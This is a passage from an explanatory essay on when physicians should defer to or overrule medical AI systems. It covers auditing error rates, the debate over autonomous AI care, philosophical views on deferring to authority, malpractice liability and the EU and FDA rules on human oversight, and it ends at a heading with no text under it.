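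Some failures have a recognisable cause. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, gives Knowable Magazine the example of a tool that is wrong on 30% of scans in which the patient moved. A hospital that knew this could send every such scan to a radiologist, whatever the tool's confidence score.

The meaning of a score can also change with the patients or equipment. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled measurements of AUC, the chance that a system scores a randomly chosen scan with cancer above one without it. AUC is 1 for a perfect system and 0.5 for guessing. The average was 0.89, but the expected range in a new setting was 0.73 to 0.96. The review concludes that each screening programme needs to test the AI on its own patients, and that the evidence doesn't yet support replacing radiologists.

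Software updates can have a similar effect. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that the share of screen-detected cancers with the top score of 10 rose from 87.1% in an older version to 93.5% in a newer one, while the share of interval cancers with that score barely changed. Under MASAI's rule, this update would have sent more detectable cancers to two radiologists, but another update could do the opposite. A hospital should therefore re-estimate its bands before it installs a new version.

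The expert's accuracy can also change. In the X-ray example, the physician's 70% accuracy on low-confidence films was estimated when she read all 1,000 films. Once she sees only the 100 hardest, she loses practice on ordinary films and may forget how much healthy wrists vary. If her accuracy on the hard films fell to 60%, she would do slightly worse on them than the system, and deferring to her would reduce accuracy. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses experts whose performance changes, and cites research on fatigue and mental underload in drivers of partly automated cars.

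To notice such a change, the hospital has to keep measuring both readers in every band. Deferral makes this difficult because the physician reads only the films she receives. The hospital gets no human reading of the other 900, so it needs an audit.

### The arithmetic of an audit

Suppose a physician reviews 300 randomly chosen films that the system decided alone and finds no errors. If the system's error rate were 1%, the chance of drawing 300 films without an error would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The hospital can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than about 1%. When a review finds no errors, this limit is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of cases reviewed.

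That calculation assumes that she recognises every error. If she recognises only 60%, a clean audit shows that the rate of errors she can recognise is at most 1%, so the limit on the true error rate is 1%/0.6, or about 1.7%. She would have to review 500 films without finding an error to bring that limit back to 1%.

The hospital can estimate what share of errors she recognises by hiding known mistakes among the films. If it plants 20 and she catches 12, her true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%, which puts the limit between 1.2% and 2.8%. The planted mistakes also have to resemble the system's real ones. If the system makes a kind of error that no physician can see on a film, reviewing more films won't reveal it, so the hospital needs CT scans or later outcomes to find it.

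False alarms make the number of flags a poor measure of the system's error rate. Suppose she also objects to 5% of the system's correct readings. Of 300 films, she would flag about 15 if the system made no errors. If it were wrong on 2% of them, she would flag about 18, made up of three or four real errors and nearly 15 false alarms. Chance alone can easily move the count by three, so it hardly distinguishes a perfect system from one with a 2% error rate.

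If she flags 18 films, the hospital can try to correct for her mistakes. The share of films she flags should equal 0.6p + 0.05(1 − p), where p is the system's error rate. With 18 flags in 300 films, this gives an estimate of 1.8%, but the uncertainty runs from zero to nearly 7%. The hospital would do better to check each flagged film with a more reliable test. Eighteen CT scans would identify the false alarms, leaving only the errors she missed as a source of doubt.

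An audit of 300 cases is far too small for a rare disease. In the Norwegian data, fewer than eight women in 1,000 had a screen-detected or interval cancer. A program that called every mammogram normal would therefore be wrong less than 1% of the time. About 10% of random samples of 300 would contain no cancers, and even a reviewer who made no mistakes would find no errors by the program in those samples.

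A flawless reviewer would have to check about 3,000 scans and find no missed cancers to show that the system misses no more than one cancer per 1,000 women it clears, or about 30,000 scans to show that it misses no more than one per 10,000. Tracking all the women's later diagnoses, as MASAI did, requires no extra reading but takes two years.

### Detecting drift across many patients

An audit measures a system's accuracy at the time of the sample, and that accuracy may later decline. The heart-sound experiment suggested that individual physicians are poorly placed to notice. Suppose a system's error rate doubles from 5% to 10%. A physician who learns the outcome of 20 readings a week would expect one error in a normal week and two after the change, but she would see two or more in about a quarter of normal weeks. A hospital that reliably audits 200 readings a week would expect 10 errors in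 a normal week and 20 after the change, and it would see 20 or more in less than 0.5% of normal weeks.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers track how common a condition is and how the mix of patients changes. Some warning signs can be detected without knowing the correct diagnoses. For example, a sudden fall in the share of X-rays that the system marks as showing a fracture might indicate a fault, but it might also mean that fewer people are breaking bones because an icy month has ended. The hospital should audit more cases before concluding that the software is at fault.

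Developers can also compare hospitals. If the share of fractures falls at one hospital but not at others using the same version, the cause is probably local, such as a new scanner. If it falls at every hospital on the day of an update, that suggests the software is the cause.

Hospitals can monitor their physicians in a similar way. Kottler recommends talking to radiologists who accept an AI's results 99 times out of 100 when the AI is only 95% accurate. On average, such a radiologist accepts at least four of every five errors. An acceptance rate of 95% would be less suspicious, but it wouldn't show that the results she rejected were the incorrect ones.

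Having enough data doesn't guarantee that anyone will analyse it. Sánchez discusses a sepsis model that hospitals had already deployed when outside researchers tested it and found an AUC of only 0.63. Routine use had not exposed the problem. A hospital that relies on a deferral rule therefore needs to assign someone to collect outcomes and give them the authority to suspend the rule when the system's performance declines.

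## Arguments over who should have the final word

If a physician's overrides usually worsen the results of a more accurate system, a hospital needs some other reason to allow them. In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argued that for much of medicine there may soon be no such reason. Emanuel is an oncologist and bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania. Their essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, appeared in *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association (AMA), which wants physicians to stay in charge.

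### The case for AI alone

The argument has three steps:

1. AI matches or outperforms physicians at five tasks, and its lead will probably grow. The tasks are getting information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing the treatment that guidelines recommend, and managing chronic disease.
2. When AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, it is also better than physicians and AI together.
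3. Patients should get whichever care is better.

Emanuel and his co-authors conclude that AI will probably be ready to do these tasks by itself in "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030. They exclude physical procedures such as surgery. They also exclude radiology, because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians there, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026).

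For the first step, they reviewed studies published since January 2024. Physicians who assessed AMIE's simulated consultations approved of how it drew out the patient's complaint in 97% of cases, compared with 50% for human doctors. AMIE prescribed appropriate treatment in 90% of cases, compared with 37% for the doctors. One of their few examples with real patients, described in Medical Economics, is a 2023 randomised trial in type 2 diabetes. Patients who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

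The second step relies mainly on the pooled experiments in which people lowered the accuracy of a better system. Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, quotes Emanuel's example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time, so that physicians' corrections would mostly add errors. Suppose a physician who is right 80% of the time supervises it on 10,000 yes-or-no cases, and their errors are independent. She would be right on eight of its ten errors and wrong on 1,998 of its correct answers. To correct as many errors as she adds, she would have to be about 250 times as likely to override the system when only she is right as when only it is right. The example is hypothetical, since even MAI-DxO solved only 83% of its NEJM cases.

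Another argument for giving AI the final word comes from chess, where computers overtook the best human players and later, by 2017, the best human–computer teams. But both partners in a chess team see the whole board, whereas a physician may know something about the patient that the system doesn't.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler defended the third step in a reply to Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, who published their reply in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*. They argue that keeping physicians in control leads to more deaths, and cite an estimate that doctors make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year. That figure shows how much harm better care could prevent, but not how much of it AI would prevent or how many new errors AI would make.

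The authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations and that language models still behave unpredictably in adversarial tests. A few recent studies also found that physicians matched or outperformed AI, for instance on cases with unusual features.

Two of the authors have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online clinic that uses AI, and his father Vinod has invested in Curai and OpenAI. The oncologist Vinay Prasad replies that most *JAMA* essays come from people who profit from what they recommend, and that he would welcome an independent rebuttal to every such article. The AMA also has an interest, because it represents the doctors whose work is at stake.

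A conflict of interest is a good reason to check how the authors chose their evidence. epocrates reports that they dismissed a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear AI advantage, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Yet some of their own favourable results came from now-outdated models. This is defensible if newer models are at least as good, since an old model's success is then better evidence about current systems than its failure is. But dismissing unfavourable results from older models also means that few published studies could count against their position.

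### Curated cases and real patients

In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Wachter (2026) agrees that AI will often outperform doctors when someone gives it curated facts, and that doctors may sometimes get in the way. He had argued that patients usually don't know which facts matter. In an Oxford study by Bean and colleagues, AI was much worse at diagnosis when laypeople described a case to it than when it received a written summary.

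Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that those laypeople were describing someone else's illness. One participant read that the patient had the worst headache of their life and told the AI about a "bad headache". They say a real patient would have reported it correctly. This is a fair criticism of the study, but real patients also forget or play down symptoms. AMIE's high scores for gathering information don't settle this, because its patients were actors working from prepared cases.

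Better evidence for giving AI the final word comes from Zeltzer and colleagues' study of 461 real online visits. An AI questioned each patient and recommended treatment, then a physician with access to its advice saw the patient and made the final recommendation. Assessors rated the AI's recommendations higher than the physicians'. However, Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* notes that the visits involved simple complaints, mostly respiratory and urinary, and that the assessors were not blinded. The AI also made no recommendation in 21% of cases because its confidence was too low. A clinic using it would still need physicians for those patients, so the study supports dividing cases between AI and physicians more than it supports removing physicians.

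Curated cases may also exaggerate how much physicians worsen a good system's results. A reader commenting on Prasad's post points out that when the case file is already accurate, a physician has no errors to correct. The reader describes a commercial record that listed one patient as both pregnant and due for prostate-cancer screening. Physicians have one less way to help if such mistakes are removed before the test.

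The claim that AI alone beats a physician working with AI also describes an average, which can hide cases where the physician knows more. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* reports that in the review of 52 clinical studies, fewer than half of the human–AI teams beat both the human alone and the AI alone. That weakens the case for a general rule of physician control, but some teams did succeed. Emanuel could reply that a hospital can't easily identify those teams in advance, as the study of bail judges suggests. To identify them, the hospital would have to measure its own physicians' overrides on each task.

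### Better processes without better outcomes

Sumant Ranji, a physician who writes about healthcare quality, accepts that AI may do well on the five tasks but doubts that this amounts to better care. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, he uses a standard distinction in his field between structures (such as staff and equipment), processes (what clinicians do) and outcomes (what happens to patients). Hospitals have spent decades improving processes that were easy to measure, and some of those improvements did little for patients.

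All five tasks are processes, and prescribing what a guideline recommends helps only if the guideline is right. An internist writing in The Blaze (*AI doesn't know you, but a good physician does*, 2026) says the evidence behind most guidelines is moderate to weak. A system that followed them perfectly would score well but still give some patients the wrong treatment.

Ranji's main example is the Kenyan trial, in which records improved but treatment failure did not clearly fall. This is a weaker objection to the *JAMA* essay than it looks, because Emanuel could blame the result on the officers who ignored the tool's advice. He could not prove they were the cause, however, without a test of the tool alone.

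Ranji wants real-world comparisons that measure patients' health, safety and experience before AI replaces clinicians. Emanuel also wants more real-world studies, but says the lack of rules on approval, liability and payment is hindering them. Khosla Ventures' *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, a later essay co-written by Vinod Khosla, asks only for a willingness to experiment with putting AI in control. This is much more modest than the *JAMA* prediction, and a skeptic like Ranji could accept it if the experiments were safe enough.

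### What the professional bodies defend

The American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to stress that AI should assist physicians. Its 2024 principles say that, with few exceptions, a person should be able to override an AI model in medical decisions. The American College of Physicians also wants AI to support physicians' decisions rather than replace them.

In the same week as the *JAMA* essay, the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society published a framework for physicians' work in the age of AI. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* summarises the framework's five responsibilities, which include keeping patients' trust, exercising clinical judgment and making sure hospitals use AI safely. The framework also states that "the objective is not to preserve every task physicians perform today".

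That leaves room for AI to take over some tasks, so the two sides disagree less about capability than the headlines suggest, and more about whether being better at the tasks is enough. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that he doesn't consider performing a diagnostic test to be the practice of medicine. He also asked whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency room.

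Many people probably wouldn't, but their reluctance doesn't show that they would be safer with a physician. Whyte's criticism of the evidence is more useful. According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, he objects that many of the studies were unblinded or simulated and that some don't support the thesis. Emanuel answers that ChatGPT is less than four years old and that his prediction concerns the next four. That is a reason to expect better systems by 2030, but the override rule applies to the systems hospitals have now.

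### Replacing one's judgment or adding to it

Philosophers disagree about what a physician should do with her own opinion when she knows that a system is more reliable than she is at some task. She could replace her opinion with the system's judgment, or treat that judgment as strong evidence and weigh it with everything else she knows.

Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority is legitimate if people do better, by the reasons that already apply to them, when they follow its instructions than when they decide for themselves. In his view, the instruction then replaces their own assessment. Someone who treats it as one more consideration will sometimes depart from it, and will tend to do so at the wrong times, because the authority is the better judge. Linda Zagzebski extended this reasoning from actions to beliefs in *Epistemic Authority* (2012).

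Raz's argument is consistent with the calculated effect of overrides when a physician can't tell which of her disagreements with the AI she is right about. If she can tell often enough, replacing her judgment with the AI's would waste what she knows.

The literature on disagreement between peers, meaning people who are equally likely to be right, mostly supports weighing the other person's answer against one's own. In a well-known example by David Christensen, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen argues that each should become much less confident. Others reply that the friend who reasoned correctly can stay confident, because the evidence supports her answer. A physician and a system that outperforms her aren't peers, so on Christensen's approach she should move further towards the system's answer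 than towards a colleague's.

#### One patient with a small clot

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes a case that shows how these views differ. A 75-year-old arrives at an emergency department short of breath, and a scan finds a small blood clot in the lung. The patient has kidney disease and has had bleeding in the gut. An imaginary AI system, PE-TER, recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The physician, Dr. Parker, would give no drugs and monitor the patient closely. Untreated clots can kill, blood thinners can cause serious bleeding, and guidelines don't settle whether to treat a clot this small.

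In the original case, PE-TER performs about as well as physicians. Suppose instead that it picks the better of the two options 90% of the time and Dr. Parker does so 80% of the time, with independent errors. If she adopts its judgment, she gives the full dose and is 90% confident. If she weighs the two opinions, she has to account for their disagreement. In 1,000 such cases, only the system would be right in 180 and only she would be right in 80, so the chance that it is right this time is 180/260, or 69%.

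She would still give the drug if both mistakes were equally harmful. At 69%, though, she has much more reason to order another test first. Raz's view allows for this, because she can follow the system's advice without believing that it is 90% likely to be right.

Now suppose the patient mentions an earlier serious bleed on the same drug that isn't in the record. If that history is three times as common among patients who would do better with monitoring, the chance that the full dose is right falls from 69% to 43%. Weighing therefore favours monitoring. Raz might favour it too, because he allowed the parties to a dispute to set aside an arbitrator's ruling if important new evidence turned up. On his view, an authority's judgment replaces the reasons it was meant to take into account, but PE-TER had no information about the bleed.

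The two views differ more over evidence that the doctor and the AI share. On the weighing view, Dr. Parker can look at the scan again and weigh her own impression alongside the AI's assessment. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment did this badly because they counted the same evidence twice, once in the AI's assessment and once in their own. Replacing their judgment with the AI's would have prevented that mistake.

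Deferring to a system would be dangerous if it meant accepting an absurd dose. Raz answered this kind of objection by distinguishing clear mistakes from large ones. If someone adds thirty numbers, exactly one of which has a decimal fraction, and gets a whole number, the sum is clearly wrong even if the error is tiny, while a sum that is off by thousands may look fine until somebody redoes it. A physician could reject a system's clear mistakes without claiming to be better at the task.

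These answers suggest a practical compromise in which Dr. Parker would defer to a better system on how to read the scan, but keep the right to act on clear mistakes and on facts the system doesn't have.

### Deferring, overruling and asking a colleague

Pozzi and colleagues reject any standard procedure for resolving such disagreements. They argue that deferring to the system treats it as an expert solely because it is accurate, and neglects what a physician learns from talking to the patient. They also think claims that AI outperforms doctors are often inflated, but the essay they dispute most directly on this point dates from 2021, before the systems in the recent comparisons existed.

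Overruling an AI system can also be dangerous. Pozzi and colleagues complain that guidelines require people to be able to override AI but rarely explain when they should. They mention the 2015 crash of the Smiler rollercoaster at Alton Towers in England, where staff overrode a computerised safety system and five people suffered serious injuries. They found little research on patients harmed because someone overruled a correct AI decision.

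Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel proposed a third option in 2022: a second physician should step in whenever the first disagrees with the AI. Pozzi and colleagues object that this takes time an emergency patient may not have, and that the second physician might suggest yet another treatment.

For yes-or-no questions, the value of a second opinion depends on how accurate the system is. Suppose a 90% accurate system works with two physicians who are each right 80% of the time, and all their errors are independent. The first physician disagrees with the system in 26% of cases, and letting the second decide those cases raises final accuracy to 92.8%. With a 97% accurate system, the same rule lowers accuracy to 95%. Accuracy would be lower if the two physicians tended to make the same mistakes.

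The rule also does not cover cases where the physician and the system agree and are both wrong. Pozzi and colleagues call attention to this "false confirmation", which can make a physician more confident in a mistake.

They propose finding out what a disagreement is about. Dr. Parker may have evidence that PE-TER lacks, such as how ill the patient looks. The two may have the same evidence but give it different weight. Or PE-TER's advice may be aimed at preventing another clot, while Dr. Parker is trying to prevent a bleed. She could then gather more evidence, consult the patient or change her plan, perhaps to a short course of blood thinners.

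This is good advice for a physician with time to think, and it explains why a simple count of overrides can be misleading. But a short course needs its own evidence of safety, even though it lies between two recommendations, because it could expose the patient to bleeding without preventing a clot. The proposal also leaves the decision to the physician's discretion, which Pozzi and colleagues criticize the guidelines for doing. Nor does the proposal address Emanuel's argument about a system that is clearly better, because PE-TER is only as good as a physician in their case.

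### What the patient wants

Even a perfect diagnosis leaves the treatment open. The table gives invented risks for the patient with the clot.

| Option | Chance of a dangerous clot | Chance of a serious bleed |
|---|---|---|
| Full-dose blood thinners | 1% | 6% |
| Monitoring only | 4% | 2% |

If the patient considers a clot and a bleed equally bad, monitoring is slightly better, because its total risk is 6% (4% clot, 2% bleed) and the drug's is 7% (1% clot, 6% bleed). If the patient considers a clot twice as bad as a bleed, the drug is better, because its weighted risk is 8 (2 × 1 + 6) and monitoring's is 10 (2 × 4 + 2). A system that knew all four percentages exactly could still recommend the wrong treatment for this patient if it didn't know how the patient weighs the two harms.

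Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, physicians at the University of Virginia and Harvard, argue that clinicians must remain the ones who weigh a patient's circumstances and accept risk, however accurate AI becomes (UVA Research News, *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI*, 2026). But in the table, the final word goes to the patient, who has to live with the result. A physician needs the final word only if she is better than the system at finding out what the patient wants, or if the patient asks her to decide.

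Doctors are sometimes better than AI at noticing what a patient needs. Chida (2026), in *The Most Important Thing AI Can't Do in Medicine*, recalls a patient she saw as a medical student, whose stomach pain she correctly attributed to irritable bowel syndrome. Her supervisor noticed that the patient was looking at the floor and asked what was worrying her. The patient's sister had just been diagnosed with advanced colon cancer, and the patient feared she had it too. They spent 15 minutes discussing the sister, the patient's fears and her future screening.

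A text-based system could not have seen her looking at the floor. But Chida didn't notice either, and the supervisor had known the patient for years. The story shows a skill that some physicians have, but many patients see a stranger who has no time for such a conversation.

Wachter thinks the *JAMA* article undervalues what physicians do besides diagnosing and choosing treatments. He compares them to doormen, whom automatic doors did not replace because they also take in parcels and listen to residents. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone. Prasad suggests that comfort need not come from a specialist, since AI could work with a nurse chosen for her bedside manner. That would preserve human contact without giving anyone a veto over the AI's diagnosis.

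Some existing arrangements already divide the decision this way. The Hindustan Times article describes UpDoc, which gives insulin instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes. Clinicians set the targets and limits, and the system calculates doses within them. A physician and patient could similarly agree on which harms matter most and leave the calculation to a better system.

Consent also requires that the patient know about the arrangement. *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (2026), a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, argues that patients have a right to know who or what exercised authority over their care. It would require disclosure when AI plays a meaningful part in a judgment, but would not guarantee a human alternative. A patient who strongly prefers a physician might want one even after learning that the AI is more accurate, and respecting her choice would mean giving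 her worse care on average.

### Someone has to answer for it

Another argument for giving physicians the final word is that someone must be answerable when treatment goes wrong. Parsons and Rodman list owning the outcome among the responsibilities AI cannot take on. *Beyond the Exam* goes further by proposing "redlines", decisions that must stay under human authority whatever AI can do, because a system that performs like a physician still can't be held accountable like one. Pozzi and colleagues add that being answerable involves explaining to patients why they received a treatment, which is difficult if the physician followed a system whose reasoning she can't inspect.

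Giving a physician responsibility for a system's errors doesn't give her control over them. With the 97% accurate system, she would make six of its 30 errors herself, and she could be sure of catching the other 24 only by also overturning 194 correct readings. If the hospital blames her for all 30, it blames her for errors she could not have prevented without causing far more. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

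The arrangement is unfair to the physician and may also harm patients. If she expects blame for following a wrong recommendation but not for overruling a right one, she has a reason to overrule the system too often. The opposite pattern of blame would encourage her to approve everything.

Those who want physicians to have the final word can reply that physicians already answer for tools they don't fully control. A doctor who prescribes a drug because of a blood test doesn't repeat the chemistry. But the laboratory is responsible for the accuracy of its machine, and the doctor for ordering the right test and for what she does with the result. Hospitals could divide responsibility for AI similarly. The developer and the hospital would be responsible for how often the system is wrong, and the physician for passing on facts the system lacked, explaining the options and acting on mistakes she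 could reasonably have noticed.

Under that division, patients would still have someone to question and someone to blame. The need for an answerable person therefore supports giving a physician the final word on the parts of a decision she can control, but not the power to overrule every result. She could also reasonably object to signing for the rest of the decision.

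## Liability and regulation of the final decision

Current law puts most of the burden on the physician, even if she could not have caught the system's error. In Medical Economics (2025), the law professor Sara Gerke says that physicians and hospitals currently carry the liability. Regulators in Europe and the United States also rely on a clinician to review an AI system's recommendations.

### Four cases under customary practice

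A patient who sues for malpractice generally has to prove that the physician breached a duty of care and that the breach caused an injury. Traditionally, a physician breaches that duty by departing from customary medical practice, although some American courts now ask what a reasonable physician would have done.

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, applied the customary standard to medical AI. They concluded, according to AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, that a physician faces liability only if she departs from standard care and injures the patient by doing so. The table applies that rule to the four possible cases, assuming that the right choice prevents the injury and the wrong one causes it. The last column applies it to a future in which physicians customarily follow the AI.

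| Physician | AI's advice | Liability now | Liability once following the AI is customary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows it | Right | None, because there is no injury | None |
| Follows it | Wrong | Only if the AI recommended non-standard care | Usually none |
| Overrides it | Right | Only if she departed from standard care | Likely, unless she can justify the override |
| Overrides it | Wrong | None, because there is no injury | None |

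Suppose an AI correctly recommends an unusual dose, but the physician gives the usual one and the patient is harmed. The physician is protected from liability because she followed customary practice. Her protection for ignoring a superior system is therefore strongest when the system is right and most physicians would be wrong. Price and colleagues concluded that the legally safest way to use AI is to confirm decisions physicians would have made anyway. In the X-ray example, a physician who used the 90%-accurate system only to confirm her own readings would still be right 80% of the time.

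Price and colleagues expect the law to change in two stages. Physicians will probably be able to defend a departure from standard care by citing the AI's advice well before courts hold them liable for rejecting it, HealthExec reports. Later, AI may become part of the standard of care. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* describes an emerging argument that physicians could then be negligent for not using a highly accurate tool. Such liability would discourage good overrides as well as bad ones, because a physician with a sound reason to reject the AI's advice will sometimes turn out to be wrong.

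Sánchez notes that using AI in medicine is not yet customary, so failing to use it is not yet negligent. The first claims naming AI as a possible factor have reached NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for England's health service, according to a September 2026 opinion article that Sánchez cites. The article advises clinicians who accept or reject a recommendation to record a reason other than the fact that the system made it. This is a useful test of a clinician's reasons when she is less accurate than the system. She has a good reason to reject a recommendation if the patient's record omits last month's bleed, but a much weaker one if she just read the scan differently and usually reads scans less well than the system.

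### How mock jurors judge an override

Juries don't necessarily apply the customary standard as lawyers describe it. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) surveyed American adults about a hypothetical patient with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose, and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. The physician's choice harmed the patient in every version. Each participant read one version and rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision.

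The analysis included 1,356 people. The researchers excluded about a third of those who finished, mostly for failing comprehension checks, but including them didn't change the result. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults recruited in 2023 (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026).

| Dose given | What the physician did | Average rating, 2020 | Average rating, 2023 |
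|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accepted the AI's advice | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Standard | Rejected advice to give the higher dose | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Higher | Accepted the AI's advice | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Higher | Rejected advice to give the standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 |

When the AI agreed with the physician, her rating rose by 1.22 points in 2020 and 0.42 in 2023, whichever dose she gave. Following custom by giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68 and 0.29. Participants therefore gave more weight to the AI's agreement than to custom in both experiments. The effects were smaller in 2023, but the question was also worded differently, so this is weak evidence that people have become less impressed by AI.

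The patient was always harmed, so the AI's advice was wrong whenever the physician accepted it and right whenever she rejected it. Participants were more forgiving of a physician who followed a bad recommendation than of one who overruled a good one.

Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on appointed medical experts. The physicians rated accepting the AI's advice at about 6, whether it recommended the standard or the higher dose. They rated rejecting advice to give the standard dose lower, at 5.31, but rated rejecting advice to give the higher dose about the same as accepting it. Replacing jurors with medical experts therefore might not better protect physicians who overrule an AI.

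*Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues. More than 1,300 people gave a verdict on a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. In the brain-bleed case, just over 56% sided with the patient when the description mentioned no AI, compared with 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed and nearly 75% when an AI had found it.

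When the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed, half of participants sided with the patient, but only a third did so when told how often the AI's negative results were wrong. A radiologist's defence lawyer would therefore want the hospital's audit figures if they showed that the AI made enough mistakes to justify doubting it.

These verdicts give radiologists a reason to follow up every abnormality an AI flags. If a radiologist dismisses a flag and is wrong, the flag becomes evidence against her, while an unnecessary scan is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit. Fear of liability therefore discourages her from rejecting false alarms, even though these are the errors she is best placed to catch, since checking a marked spot is easier than searching a whole film.

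The same group found that procedure affects blame. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 experiment in which 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% said she had failed in her duty of care if she read the scan once, after the flag. This fell to 53% if she had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result, although she missed the bleed in both cases. In the heart-sound experiment, judging first didn't improve accuracy either, so a hospital could adopt the legally safer procedure and use more of its physicians' time without improving care.

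All these participants answered questions about short written cases, without deliberating or hearing opposing experts. The percentages are poor forecasts of real verdicts, especially since most malpractice cases settle. But lawyers negotiate settlements partly by guessing what a jury would do, so the direction of the effects still matters to physicians.

### A duty without the means to perform it

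Hospitals expect physicians to rely on AI to reduce errors and also to know when it is wrong, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx*. Christopher Myers of Johns Hopkins and two co-authors argued in 2025 that this puts an "almost superhuman" burden on physicians, who usually can't see how the system reached its answer. Physicians can err by trusting bad advice or by rejecting good advice, and people tend to blame them more than the hospital, the developer or the regulator.

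Myers and his co-authors want hospitals to provide checklists, train physicians on simulated cases, track outcomes and tell physicians where the AI has proved reliable. Tracking outcomes is the most promising because it can give physicians information they lack. A physician who learns that the system often fails on patients with old injuries has a reason to override it on those patients, even though she reads films less accurately than the system does overall. A checklist with only a reminder to consider whether the AI might be wrong gives her no such reason.

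### What European law asks of the overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The table lists the main things an overseer must be able to do and how well someone less accurate than the system could do them.

| The overseer must be able to | If the system is more accurate than she is |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits | She can, if the developer and hospital give her error rates for relevant groups of patients |
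| Monitor it and detect faults | She sees too few cases to notice most gradual changes |
| Remain aware of automation bias | She can, but awareness doesn't tell her which outputs are wrong |
| Interpret its output correctly | She can, with training on what its scores mean |
| Disregard or override an output | She can, but accuracy rises only if her overrides fall mostly on its errors |
| Stop the system | She can, but needs results from many patients to know when |

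An overseer could meet every requirement in the table and still make care worse. The physician who overrides the 90%-accurate system whenever they disagree understands that it can fail, resists automation bias and uses her power to override, but she lowers the accuracy of the final decisions to 80%. Article 14 sets no minimum accuracy for the physician and the system together.

Some proposals for stronger oversight do not require that the evaluator be able to recognise the system's mistakes. A commentary by researchers at Duke and Erasmus MC, summarised in Duke Health's *Comment*, names four conditions for meaningful oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical ability to intervene. These would help a physician who can recognise the system's mistakes, but giving more time and authority to one who can't might only lead her to overturn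 more correct answers.

The duties do not yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, without changing Article 14. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, most AI-enabled devices count as high-risk because device law requires an outside body to assess them. A device already on the market by the new date generally comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. A hospital could therefore use an older system for years without Article 14 applying to it.

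The duties may also shrink before they take effect. The 2026 regulation lets the European Commission limit several requirements, including Article 14, where device law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify which requirements it will limit. A separate proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework for medical AI. The 2026 regulation also weakened the duty to train staff. Hospitals must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that each person reaches a particular level.

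### The FDA's position

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that analyses medical images as a medical device. Congress exempted some software that only advises clinicians, if the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. *Comment on Chapters 1 and 4* (Price, 2024) describes how the FDA interpreted this exemption in 2022. The software had to explain its advice in detail. It could not be for urgent decisions or offer only one recommendation, because people would tend to defer to it.

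The FDA relaxed this position in January 2026. Under its revised guidance, it does not enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. The clinician's review remains central. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* quotes FDA guidance that clinicians should "apply their own judgment when making final decisions".

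The exemption from FDA review makes the least sense for the most accurate software. Suppose an exempt program is better than the physician at choosing between two treatments. Patients depend on software the FDA has not reviewed if she mostly follows the program, and lose the benefit of its accuracy if she follows her own judgment instead. Her review is a safeguard only if she can check the program's reasons more reliably than she can choose the treatment herself. That may be true when the program cites a guideline or a blood test, but it is less likely when the advice depends on a pattern across thousands of patients.

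### Proving that oversight works

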